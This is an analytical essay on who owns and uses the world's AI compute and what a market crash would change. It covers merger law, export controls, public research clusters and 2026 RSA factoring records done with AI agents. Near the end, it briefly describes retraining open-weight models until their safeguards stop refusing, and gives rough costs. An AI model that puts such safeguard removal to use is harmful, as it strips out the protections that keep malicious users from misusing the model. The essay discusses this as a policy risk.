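Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. To add different chips together, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, so a Google TPU that does 2.3 times as many simple operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth.

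Epoch AI bases these estimates on company reports and analysts' figures. Its *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that controls them, which may not be the legal owner. Some of the 71% may therefore belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for a loan. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China.

The developers of the leading models mostly rent their chips, so a list of chip users looks different from a list of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these figures in September. The last column compares them with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025, if chips take three months to install.

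| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Likely range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

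Together the five used about 38% of running compute, or about half if chips take six months to install. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as running open-weight models and choosing posts and advertisements for social networks.

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's AI compute. In its deliberately simple illustration, the two start with 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. They would then have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Such growth was a reasonable assumption when the article came out in May, but OpenAI's revenue stopped growing for two months that autumn. Epoch AI also doubts that the industry could keep up the pace for long, because spending on AI was already close to $1 trillion a year.

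Compute can move to a leading developer without any company going bankrupt. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The chips had served xAI, which had roughly half of Anthropic's compute. Elon Musk's company still owned them, so the deal did not change the ownership figures. Compute can also move away from a leading developer, as in November, when Anthropic decided to let its lease on 50,000 H200s lapse.

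Smaller developers have far less compute than the largest ones. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds open-weight models, has contracts for 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 16 to 24 times as much, and has expanded since. Even at its smaller scale, Reflection has promised to pay SpaceX $150 million a month to use its chips.

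### What a group can afford and how it compares

Suppose a laboratory has $200,000 a year for compute. At October's price of $2.74 per H100-hour, it can rent about 73,000 hours, slightly too few to repeat the larger SEA-LION project, which took about 76,000. If a crash halves the rent, the laboratory's absolute access doubles to about 146,000 hours, enough to do that work almost twice.

Before a crash, a developer with $20 billion a year can rent 100,000 times as much compute as a laboratory with $200,000. If the crash halves the price of compute, both can rent twice as much, so cheaper compute alone does not change the laboratory's relative position.

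The gap would narrow if the developer's budget shrank. Investors fund much of OpenAI's spending and might stop, whereas a university's grant may already be fixed for several years. If the developer's budget fell to $10 billion, the ratio would halve to 50,000. Government grants could fall later, though, if a crash reduced tax revenue.

Researchers who publish their work probably have access to more compute than before, but a smaller share of the total. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often published research names the AI chips it used. Based on papers up to June, it expects about 49,000 mentions in 2026, 11% more than in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The comparison is loose because mentions don't measure how many chips a paper used, but the difference in growth is very large.

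Relative position matters most in a contest. A company selling a chatbot loses customers if a rival's is better, even if its own has improved. A historian who wants a model to sort 10,000 letters needs a fixed amount of compute, however much Google has. Most of the uses Doctorow and DeLong describe are like the historian's.

### An invented sale

In a hypothetical example, five large firms hold 70 of the world's 100 units of compute, firms about to fail hold 15, and everyone else holds the other 15.

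| Units held | Before the crash | If the five firms buy 12 | If small buyers get all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest firms | 70 | 82 | 70 |
| Failing firms | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 15 | 18 | 30 |

If the five buy 12 of the failing firms' 15 units, their share rises to 82%. If many small buyers get all 15, it stays at 70%. Small buyers gain either way, going from 15 units to 18 in the first case and 30 in the second. In the first case, compute becomes more concentrated even though small buyers get more of it.

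The sale matters less if the industry keeps building. Suppose firms add 200 new units over the next year, tripling the total as in 2025, and the five buy 140 of them. They would then hold 222 of 300 units (74%) if they had bought the failing firms' chips and 210 (70%) if they had not, so the difference would shrink from 12 points to four. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Unless a crash cuts such plans severely, who buys new chips will affect concentration more than who buys old ones.

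The hypothetical failures are also larger than any now expected. Fifteen per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be three million. If CoreWeave's lenders took all the chips pledged to them, and those chips were H100s, they would have about 720,000, less than a quarter as many.

### Cash and power

Large companies can outbid small ones partly because they borrow more cheaply. Feeley points to the capital rules for American life insurers, which lend heavily to data centres. For every $100 it lends, an insurer must set aside about $1 of capital if the borrower is rated A-, and about $9.50 if it is rated single-B. Insurers therefore prefer strong borrowers and charge weak ones more.

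A buyer that borrows at 6% can pay up to $267 million for a cluster that will earn $100 million a year for three more years, while one that borrows at 12% can pay only $240 million. That 11% advantage is modest compared with having an empty hall with power. In the earlier example of a $1 billion cluster after rents had halved, a buyer that already had such a hall could earn about $420 million from the chips, against $211 million for a lender that had to pay for space. Few newcomers can build a powered hall quickly, since American grid queues held 2,061 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage at the end of 2025.

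This advantage matters only if the large firms want the chips. In the crash Feeley expects, customers keep renting and neoclouds fail because lenders will not renew their loans, so the large firms would have good reason to buy. If demand also fell, the large firms would have idle chips of their own and shareholders who wanted them to stop spending. Epoch AI notes that their capital expenditure already takes up most of their operating profits. Small buyers would face much less competition if demand fell, and Doctorow's argument implies that they would do best in the crash that was worst for the industry.

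### Merger law

American law forbids a company from buying another company or its assets if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. This law would probably not stop the five firms in the invented example. Under the competition agencies' 2023 guidelines, officials square each firm's percentage share of a market and add up the results. They presume that a deal is harmful if it raises this total by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or leaves the buyer with more than 30% of the market.

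Suppose each of the five starts with 14% and buys a failing firm with 2.4%. Each purchase raises the index by 67 points, and the index ends at about 1,350. No deal comes near either limit, although together they raise the five firms' share from 70% to 82%. Even if one firm bought a rival with all 12 units, it would hold only 26%, and the index would be about 1,460. Officials could still object, because they can also consider whether an industry is consolidating. They might define the market more narrowly, for example as GPU rental, which would leave out chips that Meta keeps for itself.

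If a deal does break the rules, the buyer may plead the failing-firm defence, arguing that the seller would have left the market anyway. The buyer has to show that the seller was about to fail, that it could not have reorganised in bankruptcy, and that it had looked in good faith for a buyer who would harm competition less and found none. A neocloud with full servers and a loan it cannot renew would probably fail the second test, because a judge could reduce its debts and let it carry on. Core Scientific survived bankruptcy this way. Even a lower offer from a smaller company can defeat the defence if it exceeds what the assets would fetch outside the market.

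Antitrust officials normally have 30 days to decide whether to investigate a large deal more closely, but only 15 when a bankrupt company sells assets under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code. Lenders will also press for a quick sale to the highest bidder.

### Export controls

American export controls still apply to a chip after its first owner sells it. A liquidator who wants to send used H100s to China may need a licence, just as Nvidia would. The controls keep some eager buyers out of the auction, which lowers the price for the remaining bidders.

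Small bidders may not get much of that benefit. A seller has to check that a buyer won't pass the chips on to someone on the forbidden list. Checking one hyperscaler is much easier than checking the buyers of 3,300 separate servers, some of them new companies with no track record, so a lender in a hurry might prefer the single buyer.

### Public buyers

A government could buy a failed company's cluster and share it among researchers. The United States could allocate the computing time through an existing programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and models. NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and depends on private partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported that the programme is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's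 AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that about 900 research teams and educators used NAIRR in its first two and a half years.

In September the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the new centre, whose staff will build a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. The money will therefore pay mainly for people and software. If it were spent entirely on H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would rent about 290 of them for five years. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $35 million on compute every 14 hours.

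Some European systems are larger. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, each roughly equal to an H100, and cost about £225 million. If it did nothing else, it could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's, about 10²⁵ operations, in less than two months. Isambard-AI has about 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

An agency that bought a cluster after a crash could change these numbers quickly. Feeley's hypothetical cluster has about 26,700 H100s, nearly five times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI. If rents halved, the agency might have to pay $420 million to outbid a hyperscaler with an empty data hall, then about $110 million a year for power, space and staff. It could then give each of NAIRR's 900 teams about 30 H100s full-time. A national government could afford this, but it would have to decide within the few weeks of a bankruptcy auction.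 NAIRR's permanent staff could help run the cluster, though they have no budget to buy one.

### What idle GPUs did in September 2026

In September 2026 two people showed how much one person can do with spare GPUs and an AI agent. Much of the internet's encryption relies on RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor a published number into its two primes. Researchers test RSA's strength by factoring challenge numbers, and the public record had stood at 829 bits, or 250 digits, since 2020.

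On 3 September Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number using the company's Devin agent. He estimated that the job, which ran on capacity too scattered for other work, took 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $400,000 at market prices. Sixteen days later Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that he had used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. He had Claude adapt existing software to run on GPUs, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. That is equivalent to around 1,100 GPUs running continuously. At the rate Lu assumed, renting them would have cost about $890,000.

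Using idle chips still costs money, because a working GPU draws far more electricity than a waiting one. If these GPUs used as much power as H100s, the second job needed about $34,000 of electricity. A company that has already paid for its chips and buildings can therefore use idle time for around 4% of the market price.

Factoring suits scattered machines because most of the work splits into independent pieces. In 1994, about 600 volunteers contributed to an earlier record over the internet. A university with 90 second-hand servers of eight GPUs each could match the September calculation in about 15 days if its chips were as fast. It would not need to link them closely for most of the work. Training a large model on the same servers would take more than a year.

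But Lu worked at the company whose idle GPUs he used, and Weis works at Anthropic. Their employers had spare capacity during a shortage, when many small customers could not rent 64 older chips. This suggests that owners tend to offer spare compute to their own staff first, and that outsiders get it only if somebody sets up a way to share it.

The records did not endanger ordinary online banking, which relies on 2,048-bit keys. Ivezic (2026) judged in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that conventional computers still could not break keys of that size. Weis thinks that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. His result gave the owners of those systems a reason to replace them, but it also gave criminals evidence that the attack was becoming affordable.

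### The risks of spreading compute and of concentrating it

The Bank of England warned on 26 November that open-weight models could put advanced AI in the hands of malicious users. These models may be cheaper to run than closed ones, "with safeguards more easily disabled or removed", Morningstar quotes the report as saying. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and can refuse requests or cut off users, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. British government researchers have found that open models may lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months, according to UK Finance, which represents British banks. If so, banks have less than a year to prepare for the capabilities of each leading model to become openly available.

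Cheap compute would add to this danger, but probably not by much for most attackers. Fine-tuning the smaller SEA-LION model took about $3,200 of compute, and removing a similar model's safeguards should not cost more. A criminal who can already generate a billion tokens for as little as $120 gains little when the price falls to $60. Halving the price matters much more for jobs the size of the September factoring runs, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of the added risk comes from the release of capable weights, which has already happened.

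More compute would also help people check AI systems. Researchers with a salvaged server could examine the internals of an open model, test how easily its safeguards can be removed, or study why it gives a harmful answer. The National Science Foundation lists interpretability and security research among NAIRR's aims. However, outsiders can't examine a closed model's weights no matter how many GPUs they have, so cheap hardware would improve scrutiny mainly where developers already permit it.

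Competition is the other argument for spreading compute. If five firms owned 82% of it, smaller developers would have to rent from companies that sell rival models, and those companies could raise prices or favour their own products. The five firms could also all fail at once. In the same report, the Bank of England warned that banks' reliance on common technologies and providers was making it easier for trouble to spread between them. That warning is a reason to spread compute, whereas the Bank's concern about too many people having powerful models is a reason to concentrate it.

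Wider ownership of compute would make some rules harder to enforce. Officials can keep track of compute because only a few companies buy tens of thousands of chips, and a cluster of that size needs as much electricity as a town. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. A crash that cut the cost of such a run from about $16 million to $3.5 million would let many more organisations exceed that threshold, and regulators would have to supervise universities and start-ups as well as large companies.

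Scattered second-hand servers would pose less of a problem for such rules. Covenant-72B, which independent sites trained over the internet, used about a twentieth of the training compute set as the EU's threshold. A university's server is also easy to find if the seller records who bought it. Officials would have more trouble tracing chips that passed through several small companies or left the country. Epoch AI's figures leave out smuggled chips, which shows that nobody has a full count even now.

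Oversight depends mostly on the number of owners, while the benefits to science and competition depend on how many people can use the chips. A large cluster can have one known owner and hundreds of users, as a public research cluster does. Private owners could offer the same arrangement, and SpaceX's offer of its 50,000 H200s to new tenants is a step towards it if SpaceX accepts small tenants. But users would keep their access only as long as the owner found it worthwhile, and when demand recovered the owner could rent the chips to a tenant like Anthropic again.
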